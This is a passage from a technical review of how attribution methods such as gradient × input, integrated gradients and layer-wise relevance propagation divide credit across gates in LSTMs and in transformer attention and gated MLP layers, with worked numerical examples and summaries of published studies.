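# Attribution methods built for LSTMs and their descendants in transformer interpretability

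## What attribution means, and why a gate makes it ambiguous

An attribution method divides a neural network's output among its inputs. If a network scores a film review as negative, for example, the method gives each word a number meant to measure how much that word contributed to the score. The same method can also stop partway through the network and assign numbers to its internal parts instead.

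Most of the early work on attribution concerned image classifiers. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups adapted the methods to the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then the usual network for text. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward, which it controls by multiplying one computed number by another. There is more than one defensible way to divide the credit for a product, and the groups chose differently. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, also multiplies computed numbers together, so anyone who traces a computation inside one faces the same choice.

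### Attribution, baseline and conservation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a network $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. They use a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome, usually without noticing, with what would have happened without the cause. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. For text, it might be zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word.

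Choosing a baseline takes judgement. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the original sequence. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, got sensible scores from an LSTM only after long experimentation and correspondence with a method's inventors, and settled on a string of full stops as the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the baseline in general terms, as an uninformative input that the model scores near zero.

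Conservation is the property that the attributions sum to the output being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness and state it relative to the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Relevance propagation is a family of methods that pass the output backwards through the network layer by layer. Each unit passes to the units below exactly the amount it received. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares this to the conservation of electric charge in a circuit. If the output at the baseline is zero, the two versions require the same total. Conservation allows a reader to treat an attribution as a share of the output, and it matters most where the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

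Attribution is unambiguous for a linear function. The simplest method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. For $3x + 2y$ at $x = 1$, $y = 4$, with zero as the baseline, it gives 3 to $x$ and 8 to $y$. These sum to the output, 11, and other methods should give the same attributions.

### The LSTM

At each step $t$ an LSTM takes in the embedding $x_t$ of the current word and its own output $h_{t-1}$ from the step before. In the notation of Murdoch and colleagues it computes

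$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
From these it computes its new memory,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

and from the memory its new output,

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The $W$, $V$ and $b$ are learned weights. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $c_t$ is the memory, or cell state.

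Three of these vectors are gates. Each entry of a gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes and multiplies into another value, called the signal, to control how much of it passes. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) says that gates get their name from this multiplication. Despite its letter, $g_t$ is a signal, and it holds the new content for the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of that content enters. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, where a value of 1 keeps an entry whole and a value of 0 erases it. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into $h_t$, which feeds the next step and, after the last word, the classifier.

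### The transformer

A transformer has no memory of this kind. It holds one vector for every position in the text, and each layer reads those vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the idea of this running sum as the residual stream. With $r_t$ for the stream at position $t$ and $N$ for normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size, one layer has the standard form that *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) also starts from:

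$$r'_t = r_t + \mathrm{Attn}(N(r))_t, \qquad r^{\text{next}}_t = r'_t + \mathrm{MLP}(N(r'_t))$$

The attention part moves information between positions. At position $t$, each attention head outputs a weighted sum $\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a linear function of the normalised stream at position $j$. The weights $A_{tj}$, called the head's attention pattern, sum to 1. The head computes them by comparing a vector from position $t$ with a vector from each position $j$.

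The other part, the MLP or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. In current models it is usually gated, meaning that one branch multiplies another. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, counts the move to such a layer, SwiGLU, among the modest refinements that separate recent open models from GPT-2. The formula comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

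This gate's value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is about 2.86 at $z = 3$ and about −0.27 at $z = -1$.

A transformer therefore multiplies computed quantities in at least three places: the attention pattern multiplies the values $v_j$, the normalising factor multiplies the stream, and one branch of the MLP multiplies the other. The resemblance to an LSTM goes further than the mere presence of products. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, unrolled the cell update over all earlier steps and obtained

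$$c_t = \sum_{j} \Big( i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k \Big) \odot g_j$$

An LSTM's memory is a weighted sum of past signals, with weights computed from its gates, much as an attention head's output is a weighted sum of values. But an LSTM has a separate weight for every entry of the memory, while a head has a single weight per position. The LSTM's weights can also only shrink as the sentence goes on, and they need not sum to 1. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) draws a similar parallel inside the transformer, between attention and the gated MLP.

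### Dividing one product

Suppose a forget gate has a value of 0.8 and multiplies a memory value of 5, giving 4. Attribution methods applied to LSTMs differ in how they divide this 4 between the gate and the memory value.

Gradient × input multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. A small increase in the gate raises the product by five times that increase, so the gate's score is 5 × 0.8 = 4. A small increase in the signal raises the product by 0.8 times that increase, so the signal's score is 0.8 × 5 = 4. The scores add up to 8, twice the output.

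Two rules from relevance propagation fix the shares in advance. The half rule gives each factor half of the product, so the gate and the signal get 2 each. The signal-take-all rule gives the signal all 4 and the gate 0. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) tests both rules.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients on the way:

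$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A natural baseline here is an empty memory, 0, and a gate of 0.5, the sigmoid's output when its input is zero. Along the line, the signal is $5\alpha$ and averages 2.5, while the gate averages 0.65. The gate changes by 0.3, so its attribution is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and the signal changes by 5, so its attribution is 5 × 0.65 = 3.25.

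| Method | Gate (0.8) | Signal (5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Half rule | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Signal-take-all rule | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0.5, 0) | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4 |

Only gradient × input breaks conservation, and it does so for any product, because it credits each factor with the whole product. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show the same inflation in a purchasing budget. Spending is quantity times price times exchange rate, and over a quarter the three go from 4, 1 and 1 to 5, 12 and 1.5. Multiplying each change by its gradient at the end point attributes a total of 130.5 to the three factors, although spending rose by only 86. The scores of 4 and 4 therefore cannot be shares of the output, but each correctly measures how much the output falls when that factor is set to zero and the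 other is left alone.

The other three methods all conserve the output, so conservation does not distinguish them. They differ in how they assign the terms of the expanded product. Writing the gate and the signal each as a baseline plus a change gives (0.5 + 0.3) × (0 + 5), which expands into four terms, two of them zero. The term 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 clearly goes to the signal, since it contains no change in the gate. The term 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 exists only because both factors changed, and integrated gradients splits it evenly between them. Financial analysts face the same problem when they ask whether a portfolio beat its benchmark through the choice of sectors or of stocks. According to Sun and Sundararajan, they usually report the shared part as a separate slack term, which gives them little information.

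Further axioms can determine the division, but only after someone has made the contested choices. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) distinguishes completeness, which requires a method to distribute the joint term, from other axioms, such as symmetry, which determine which inputs receive it. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) likewise need completeness and several other conditions to single out integrated gradients, and they note that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. For plain products, Sun and Sundararajan proved the stronger result that, with a fixed baseline, a short list of axioms allows exactly one division, which here is 0.75 and 3.25. But one of those axioms requires the method to treat all variables alike apart from their values, and a defender of the signal-take-all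 rule would reject it because they think a gate and a signal are different kinds of thing.

The fixed baseline is the other contested choice. If the baseline sets both the gate and the signal to 0, integrated gradients assigns 2 to each, as the half rule does. If it keeps the gate at 0.8 and sets only the signal to 0, the signal gets all 4, as it does under signal-take-all. If it keeps the signal at 5 and sets the gate to 0, the gate gets all 4. The product is zero at each of these baselines, so the usual advice to pick a baseline with a near-zero output does not rule any of them out. For a single product, at least, much of the disagreement over rules is about what counts as the gate being absent.

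Levy and colleagues give one reason not to dismiss the gate as something that only passes signals along. When they removed the gates and memory cell from a language model, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 78.8 to 126.1. When they kept the gates but computed the signal $g_t$ from the current word alone, perplexity was 76.0, slightly better than the original. The gates evidently did most of the context handling in these models. This does not by itself refute a rule that gives gates no credit, because the rule scores words, and words also reach the output through signals.

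### What gated recurrence adds

An LSTM chains thousands of such products, and three features of the chain make attribution harder than the single product suggests.

Gates can saturate, which means they reach the flat region of a function such as the sigmoid or tanh, where the gradient is near zero although the input matters. Suppose the words of a sentence raise the input of a sigmoid gate from 0 to 5. The gate rises from 0.5 to about 0.993, a change of 0.49. The gradient at 5 is about 0.0066, so gradient × input attributes only 0.033 to the words, about a fifteenth of the actual change. Removing one input at a time can also miss the effect. Shrikumar and colleagues built a small two-input network whose output levels off once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, so removing them one at a time makes both appear irrelevant.

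Trained LSTMs do operate in this region. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code and counted how often each gate fell below 0.1 or rose above 0.9. In the upper layers, gates were often at one extreme or the other, and several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time. First-layer gates were far more spread out, which the researchers could not explain. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed comparing activations with a reference activation, instead of using a gradient, to address saturation in recurrent memory units.

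**Forget gates multiply over many steps.** In the unrolled formula, every forget gate between step $j$ and step $t$ scales the signal from step $j$. After twenty steps, 12% of the signal is left if each gate is 0.9, and 82% if each is 0.99. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues showed, for a slightly simplified LSTM, that the relevance of an early word shrinks by the same product, and then proposed an LSTM with its forget gate fixed at 1.

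Some of this fading is accurate, since a memory that the network has erased should get no credit. But attribution can also fade when the influence does not. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs on synthetic series of 100 steps in which only a known block of steps carried the label. With the block in the middle, the LSTM classified 98.6% of cases correctly, so it must have used those steps. Yet the overlap between the gradient map and the true block was 0.000, where 1 would be perfect. The measure is harsh, since even their redesigned LSTM, which gave every step a direct path to the output, scored only 0.124. Their result for a block at the start of the series is weaker evidence, because the ordinary LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time on that two-class task, which left little to attribute.

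Reducing one of the two problems can also worsen the other. A forget gate close to 1 preserves an old signal, but at that value it is saturated, so the gradient assigns almost no credit to the words that kept it open.

**Gate and signal depend on the same inputs.** The equations for $i_t$ and $g_t$ both use $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. If a single word determined both factors, the split between them would not matter, because that word would receive both shares. In a sentence, the current word affects the gate that multiplies content from earlier words, and earlier words affect the gate that multiplies content from the current one. How a method divides credit between gate and signal therefore affects how much credit each word gets. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by disconnecting the input and output gates from the current word, so that it enters only through $g_t$.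 Earlier words still affect those gates through $h_{t-1}$. A gated MLP in a transformer has the same problem, because both of its branches read the same vector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network scores "good" alone at +3, "not" alone at −0.5 and "not good" at −2. The separate scores add up to +2.5, so the effect of "not" on "good" contributes −4.5. Assigning that −4.5 to "not" gives −5 for "not" and +3 for "good". Splitting it equally gives −2.75 and +0.75, and assigning it to "good" gives −0.5 and −1.5. Each pair sums to −2, so whether "good" counts as positive or negative depends on the convention.

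Arras, Osman and colleagues measured one version of this on a trained LSTM, using the signal-take-all rule. Over 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation received an average relevance of +2.5 towards the negative class and the positive word −1.4. The rule passes no relevance through gates, so the negation's score must have reached it through the signals. Murdoch and colleagues gave the interaction its own score instead of dividing it between the words. They subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", a pattern that a list with one score per word cannot show.

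## Relevance propagation in LSTMs, where the gate receives no credit

The argument for giving a gate no credit starts from its purpose. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates to the LSTM in 1997 to control what enters and leaves the memory. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, including Hochreiter, conclude that a gate controls the flow of information and is not itself information. If the word "terrible" reaches a sentiment classifier's output through a half-open gate, then on this view the word supplied the information and the gate only set how much of it arrived.

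Researchers who assign the gate no credit mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. Because LRP passes relevance back one layer at a time, it needs a rule for every kind of operation in the network. The original rules covered weighted sums and activation functions, but an LSTM also needs a rule for products.

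### The epsilon rule for weighted sums

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) explains the rule for weighted sums using the example of a woman with two part-time jobs. If she earns 300 from the first job and 100 from the second, and keeps 320 after tax, the rule attributes 240 of her take-home pay to the first job and 80 to the second, in proportion to her gross pay from each. A gradient would instead measure how much she would keep from one more hour of work.

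In a network, let unit $j$ compute $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and have relevance $R_j$. The epsilon rule gives each unit $i$ below it

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. It also absorbs a little relevance, as does the bias $b_j$, so the words' scores sum to the output only approximately. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) tried spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs, which restores exact conservation. That version did slightly worse when they deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the classifier's accuracy, so they preferred the approximate version.

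At an activation function such as tanh, LRP assigns the input all the relevance that the output received. The tax in Hao's example works the same way.

### The signal-take-all rule

For a product $p = q\,s$ of a gate $q$ and a signal $s$, Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed

$$R_q = 0, \qquad R_s = R_p$$

The rule does not use the gate's value directly, but they argue that the value has already had its effect by helping to determine $R_p$. Suppose again that the gate is 0.8 and the memory value is 5, and that the network adds their product, 4, to another term of 6. The product gets two fifths of the sum's relevance, and the memory value inherits all of that share. With a gate of 0.2, the product would be 1 and the sum 7, so the memory value would get only a seventh.

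So a nearly closed gate does reduce the signal's credit, but this only accounts for the size of the signal's score. The words that closed the gate still receive no credit, and the only justification for that is the intuition about controlling flow.

### The deep Taylor argument

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues later justified the rule mathematically using deep Taylor decomposition. This method approximates a unit's relevance by a simple function of its inputs, finds a nearby point where that function is zero (a root), and expands the function around it. Each first-order term is then one input's share of the relevance.

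Let $q = \sigma(u)$ and $s = \tanh(v)$. Their relevance model for the product is

$$\hat R_p(u, v) = \sigma(u)\,\tanh(v)\,\kappa$$

where the constant $\kappa$ makes the model match the actual relevance. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the model can only be zero where $\tanh(v) = 0$, which means $v = 0$. The nearest root keeps $u$ as it is and moves $v$ to 0. Expanding around it gives

$$\hat R_p(u,v) \approx \underbrace{\sigma'(u)\,\tanh(0)\,\kappa\,(u-u)}_{\text{gate}} + \underbrace{\sigma(u)\,\tanh'(0)\,\kappa\,v}_{\text{signal}}$$

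The gate's term vanishes. It would vanish at any other root too, because every root has $\tanh(v) = 0$.

The signal's term does not exactly equal the relevance it should account for. Since $\tanh'(0) = 1$, the term is $\sigma(u)\,\kappa\,v$, while the model's value is $\sigma(u)\,\kappa\tanh(v)$. The term is 8% too large at $v = 0.5$ and more than twice too large at $v = 2$, where tanh has flattened and $\tanh(v)$ is only 0.96. The rule still assigns $R_p$ to the signal. If the LSTM used the identity or a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) in place of tanh, the term and the model's value would match exactly.

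This argument supports the rule, but its conclusion depends on the choice of root. Setting $v$ to 0 while leaving $u$ unchanged amounts to choosing the baseline at which integrated gradients also gives all the credit to the signal. The derivation adds a reason for this choice: a sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so there is no zero to compare it with. A reader who thinks the natural comparison is a nearly closed gate will not find this decisive. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that a different rule seems appropriate when the signal also has a sigmoid.

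### Back through the memory cell

The two rules together determine how relevance propagates back through an LSTM's memory. For one memory entry, let $p_t = i_t g_t$ be the content added at step $t$, so $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + p_t$. Let $R$ be the relevance of the final memory $c_T$, and let $\rho = R / c_T$ be the relevance per unit of memory.

The epsilon rule, without its stabiliser, divides $R$ between the two terms of the sum. The new content $p_T$ gets $\rho\,p_T$, and the retained memory $f_T c_{T-1}$ gets $\rho f_T c_{T-1}$. Signal-take-all then passes all of the retained memory's relevance to $c_{T-1}$ and none to $f_T$. One step further back, $p_{T-1}$ gets the fraction $p_{T-1}/c_{T-1}$ of that amount, which is $\rho f_T\, p_{T-1}$. Repeating this for $k$ steps gives

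$$R(p_{T-k}) = \rho \; p_{T-k} \prod_{j=T-k+1}^{T} f_j$$

Suppose the memory starts empty and an LSTM writes 2, then 1.2, then 0.5. The forget gate is 0.9 at the second step and 0.5 at the third. The memory is therefore 2, then 0.9 × 2 + 1.2 = 3, then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If the final memory has relevance 10, then $\rho = 5$:

- The third content gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.
- The second gets 5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 3.
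- The first gets 5 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5.

The shares sum to 10. The oldest content still has the largest share, because it was large to begin with and the gates kept 45% of it.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues derived the formula for a cell whose signal $g_t$ reads only the current word. In a standard LSTM $g_t$ also reads the previous output $h_{t-1}$, which opens a second route to earlier steps. Hao writes out the fuller version, in which the previous memory collects relevance from both:

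$$R(c_{t-1}) = R(c_t)\,\frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t} + R(h_{t-1})$$

This second route also runs through a signal, not through a gate.

### Rules that give the gate a share

Other researchers gave the gate some of the relevance. In a 2017 paper on machine translation, Ding and colleagues divided a product's relevance in proportion to the values of its factors. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proposed both this proportional rule and the half rule in *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning. Arras, Osman and colleagues added a variant that uses absolute values. Here are all four rules applied to a gate of 0.8, with signals of 5 and −0.7. In both cases, the product's relevance equals its value.

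| Rule | Gate's fraction | Signal 5: gate, signal | Signal −0.7: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | 0, 4 | 0, −0.56 |
| Proportional | $q/(q+s)$ | 0.55, 3.45 | −4.48, 3.92 |
| Absolute | $\lvert q\rvert/(\lvert q\rvert+\lvert s\rvert)$ | 0.55, 3.45 | −0.30, −0.26 |
| Half | $1/2$ | 2, 2 | −0.28, −0.28 |

The last column shows the problem with the proportional rule, which adds the gate to the signal although the network multiplies them. When the signal is negative, the sum can be close to zero, and the shares then become far larger than the product they are supposed to divide. In their sentiment experiment, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues had to raise this rule's stabiliser to 0.2 to get stable results, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

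The proportional rule also has a Taylor argument. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expand the product of two positive factors $x_1$ and $x_2$ around the point $(a, a)$, which gives the first-order terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ shrinks to zero, the ratio of these terms approaches $x_1 : x_2$, but both terms shrink to zero too. In the limit they account for none of the product, and only their ratio supports the rule. The 2019 chapter, which Arjona-Medina co-wrote, does not list the proportional rule among those that follow from deep Taylor decomposition. The version preferred in *RUDDER* first rescales each factor so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which at least makes the two comparable.

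Halving has a different defect, which shows up over many steps. Under the half rule, the previous memory gets only half of what the retained memory received, and the forget gate gets the rest. Content written $k$ steps before the end passes through $k$ forget gates, so

$$R(p_{T-k}) = 2^{-k}\,\rho\; p_{T-k} \prod_{j=T-k+1}^{T} f_j$$

If all the contributions to the memory have the same sign, everything to the right of $2^{-k}$ is at most $R$, so at most $2^{-k}$ of the relevance is left on the direct path through the cell. (If the signs differ, the relevance can exceed this bound, because one contribution may be larger than the sum.) In the three-step example, the first content gets 1.125 instead of 4.5. After ten steps, less than 0.1% can remain, even if every forget gate was 1 and the memory therefore kept the content perfectly.

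The missing relevance goes to the gates and can still reach words through the gates' inputs. It may well reach the wrong words, since on standard LSTMs all three alternatives identified influential words hardly better than chance.

Signal-take-all has also been criticized outside work on LSTMs. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) applies LRP to a network that computes its attention weights by multiplying a signal branch by a gate branch. It splits the relevance between them according to absolute size, on the grounds that both branches help determine the weight.

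### Backpropagation with the gates held constant

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that LRP is gradient × input with two changes to the backward pass, although it looks like a distinct procedure with a separate rule for each layer. Their proofs use derivations and programming tricks from earlier work.

Let $\delta_z$ be the number that the backward pass computes for a unit $z$ (the gradient, in ordinary backpropagation), and define the unit's relevance as $R_z = z\,\delta_z$. The proof then proceeds one operation at a time.

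**Weighted sums need no change.** Backpropagation gives $\delta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j$. Multiplying by $z_i$ and substituting $\delta_j = R_j / z_j$ gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

which is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$.

At a product, one treats the gate $q$ as a constant, so $\delta_q = 0$ and $\delta_s = q\,\delta_p$. The gate therefore receives zero relevance, and the signal $s$ receives $s\,q\,\delta_p = p\,\delta_p = R_p$, as signal-take-all requires.

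To pass relevance through an activation function $\varphi$ unchanged, one replaces the slope $\varphi'(z)$ used in backpropagation with the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$ and treats that ratio as a constant too.

The ratio protects LRP from saturation. At $z = 3$ the slope of tanh is about 0.01, while the ratio is 0.33. For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same, 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP with a vanishing $\epsilon$ therefore gives the same scores as gradient × input, as Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) report in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*.

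The modified backward pass also needs no stabiliser, because it never divides by a sum that might be close to zero. The same method applies to transformers, where one freezes the attention pattern instead of the gate.

The equivalence also shows that LRP computes exact contributions to a simplified version of the LSTM, in which every gate and ratio is frozen at its value for a given sentence. This frozen version is a linear function of the word embeddings and biases. It matches the real network on that sentence but can differ if a word changes, because the real network's gates would change too.

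### Cells redesigned to be easier to explain

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also tried changing the network instead of the rule. An appendix to *RUDDER* describes an LSTM cell for use with LRP, and Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues took it up in their chapter:

$$g_t = a\,\sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), \qquad i_t = \sigma(V_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The cell also has an output gate, which like the input gate reads only $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate is fixed at 1, so the product of forget gates disappears from the relevance formula. The cell input $g_t$ is a sigmoid scaled up by a factor $a$ of 2, 3 or 4, and is therefore always positive. Since the memory starts at zero and can only grow, contributions never cancel, and each one gets a simple share of the final memory's relevance $R$:

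$$R(g_t) = \frac{i_t\, g_t}{\sum_\tau i_\tau\, g_\tau}\; R$$

A memory that can only grow will drift upwards on irrelevant input. The designers counter this with negative biases, typically between −1 and −5, which keep $i_t$ and $g_t$ small by default. They also describe a cell without an output gate and one with no gates at all. They expect these simplified networks to solve the same problems in principle, but perhaps with more memory cells. *RUDDER* warns that a network may still use its remaining gates, and that giving them no relevance can then lead to inconsistencies.

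The chapter contains an example of this. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag, and it receives the reward at the end of the episode. A redesigned LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, learned to predict the reward. The network stored whether the agent had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. The half and proportional rules both detected the moneybag, although a little relevance remained in the cell.

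This is a problem for the view that gates only control information, because whether the coins counted was itself information, and it reached the prediction through a gate. The chapter therefore recommends signal-take-all for standard LSTMs and giving the gates a share of the relevance in the redesigned ones.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues cared about such cases because *RUDDER* uses attribution to train agents. An agent struggles to learn which action to repeat when the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. They train an LSTM to predict the total reward from the whole episode, divide the prediction among the steps, and give the agent each step's share as an immediate reward. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged even if the division is poor, though a good division speeds up learning.

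*RUDDER* considers three ways of dividing the prediction among the steps: LRP, integrated gradients, and differences between successive predictions. Its preferred method is the third, in which the LSTM predicts the total reward at every step and each step is credited with the change in the prediction. LRP and integrated gradients both let later events affect an earlier step's share, which tends to make the new rewards noisy. On 52 Atari games, *RUDDER* learned faster than a standard method on 32 and slower on 20, and it finished with the higher score on 29. Because all the reported experiments used differences, these results are modest evidence for redistributing rewards but no evidence for relevance propagation.

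### What the rule found in trained LSTMs

Researchers have mostly applied signal-take-all to language. Arras, Montavon and colleagues scored every word in 2,210 film-review sentences for the class "very positive". The highest scores included "funnier", "charm" and "polished", and the lowest included "wrong", "n't" and "forgettable". Squared gradients, which have no sign, put "broken-down" and "lackadaisical" near the top of the same list.

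The rule worked less well for summarisation. In *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) applied it to an LSTM that summarises news articles, computing a separate map of the article for each of the first 50 words of the summary. The maps were nearly identical, even for words as unrelated as "the" and "investigation". For some articles, deleting the highest-scoring words damaged the summary much more than deleting the lowest-scoring ones. For others it made little difference, and it was impossible to tell from the maps which were reliable. The network also wrote poor summaries, which may partly explain these results.

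Hao asked whether an LSTM language model chooses between "is" and "are" by finding the verb's subject or by relying on some accidental regularity in its training text. Hao took an existing two-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, gave it the beginnings of sentences built from fixed templates, and distributed the score difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms over the preceding words.

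| Example (the last word is the verb to predict) | Correct verb form | Subject noun has the largest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87% | 46% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

Across all the templates, the two percentages correlated at 0.65. A word's frequency in the training text had almost no correlation with its relevance (−0.08). Hao concludes that the model does match verbs with their subjects, except in sentences like the one about the officers, where the verb inside the clause ("hate") received the most relevance on average. Hao attributes the model's few successes above chance to "Clever Hans" luck, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's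 face.

The correlation is based on only a few templates, and the last row of the table does not fit it. In "The farmers smile and swim", most of the relevance went to "smile" and "and". This is a good strategy because two coordinated verbs share a subject, so a low score for the subject is not always a sign of bad reasoning.

The verb "like" caused many of the errors, presumably because it is also a preposition. Excluding sentences with "like" or "likes" raised accuracy on one template with a long verb phrase from 81% to 95%.

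"The" often received as much relevance as the nouns, although it is the same in the singular and the plural. This is probably not an artefact of the method, since Hao found that accuracy on the surgeon template fell from 84% to 65% when the sentences began with a lower-case "the". A capital letter marks the start of a sentence, where the subject usually stands, so it could help the model locate the subject.

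Hao treats the gates as fixed operators, following Arras, Montavon and colleagues, so these scores cover only what reached the verb through signals. The model has to retain "surgeon" while it processes "in front of the ministers". If those words help by keeping a forget gate open, they get no credit for it.

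## Relevance propagation in transformers and state-space models

In a transformer, LRP again needs a rule for products of computed quantities, along with new rules for layers that an LSTM lacks. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer, but only to score attention heads, so it did not propagate relevance back to the input words. In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues worked more systematically, starting from gradient × input, identifying the layers that break conservation, and changing only those.

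### Where gradient × input breaks conservation

The sum of gradient × input over a layer's inputs measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow by the same proportion. This sum equals the output only if the output grows by that proportion too. In attention, the output can grow faster or slower than the inputs, and in normalisation it hardly grows at all.

In a simple example, one token in an attention head reads from two source tokens. Its query is 1, the source tokens' keys are 1.6 and 0.5, and their values are 4 and −4. Multiplying the query by each key gives attention scores of 1.6 and 0.5. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving an attention pattern of 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2.

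Scaling everything up enlarges the values, but it also enlarges the query and the keys, which sharpens the pattern. Gradient × input counts all of this. The values receive 3 and −1, the query receives 1.65, and the two keys together receive another 1.65. The total is 5.3, for an output of 2. Ali and colleagues derive the general form of the surplus:

$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(s, v)\,\delta_o$$

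Here $s$ is the attention scores, $v$ is the values and $\delta_o$ is the gradient at the head's output. The covariance weights each source token by the attention pattern, and it is 1.65 in the example. Gradient × input therefore overcounts some heads and undercounts others, depending on how the scores vary with the values.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by $\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Doubling the input barely changes the result, so the scores sum to almost nothing:

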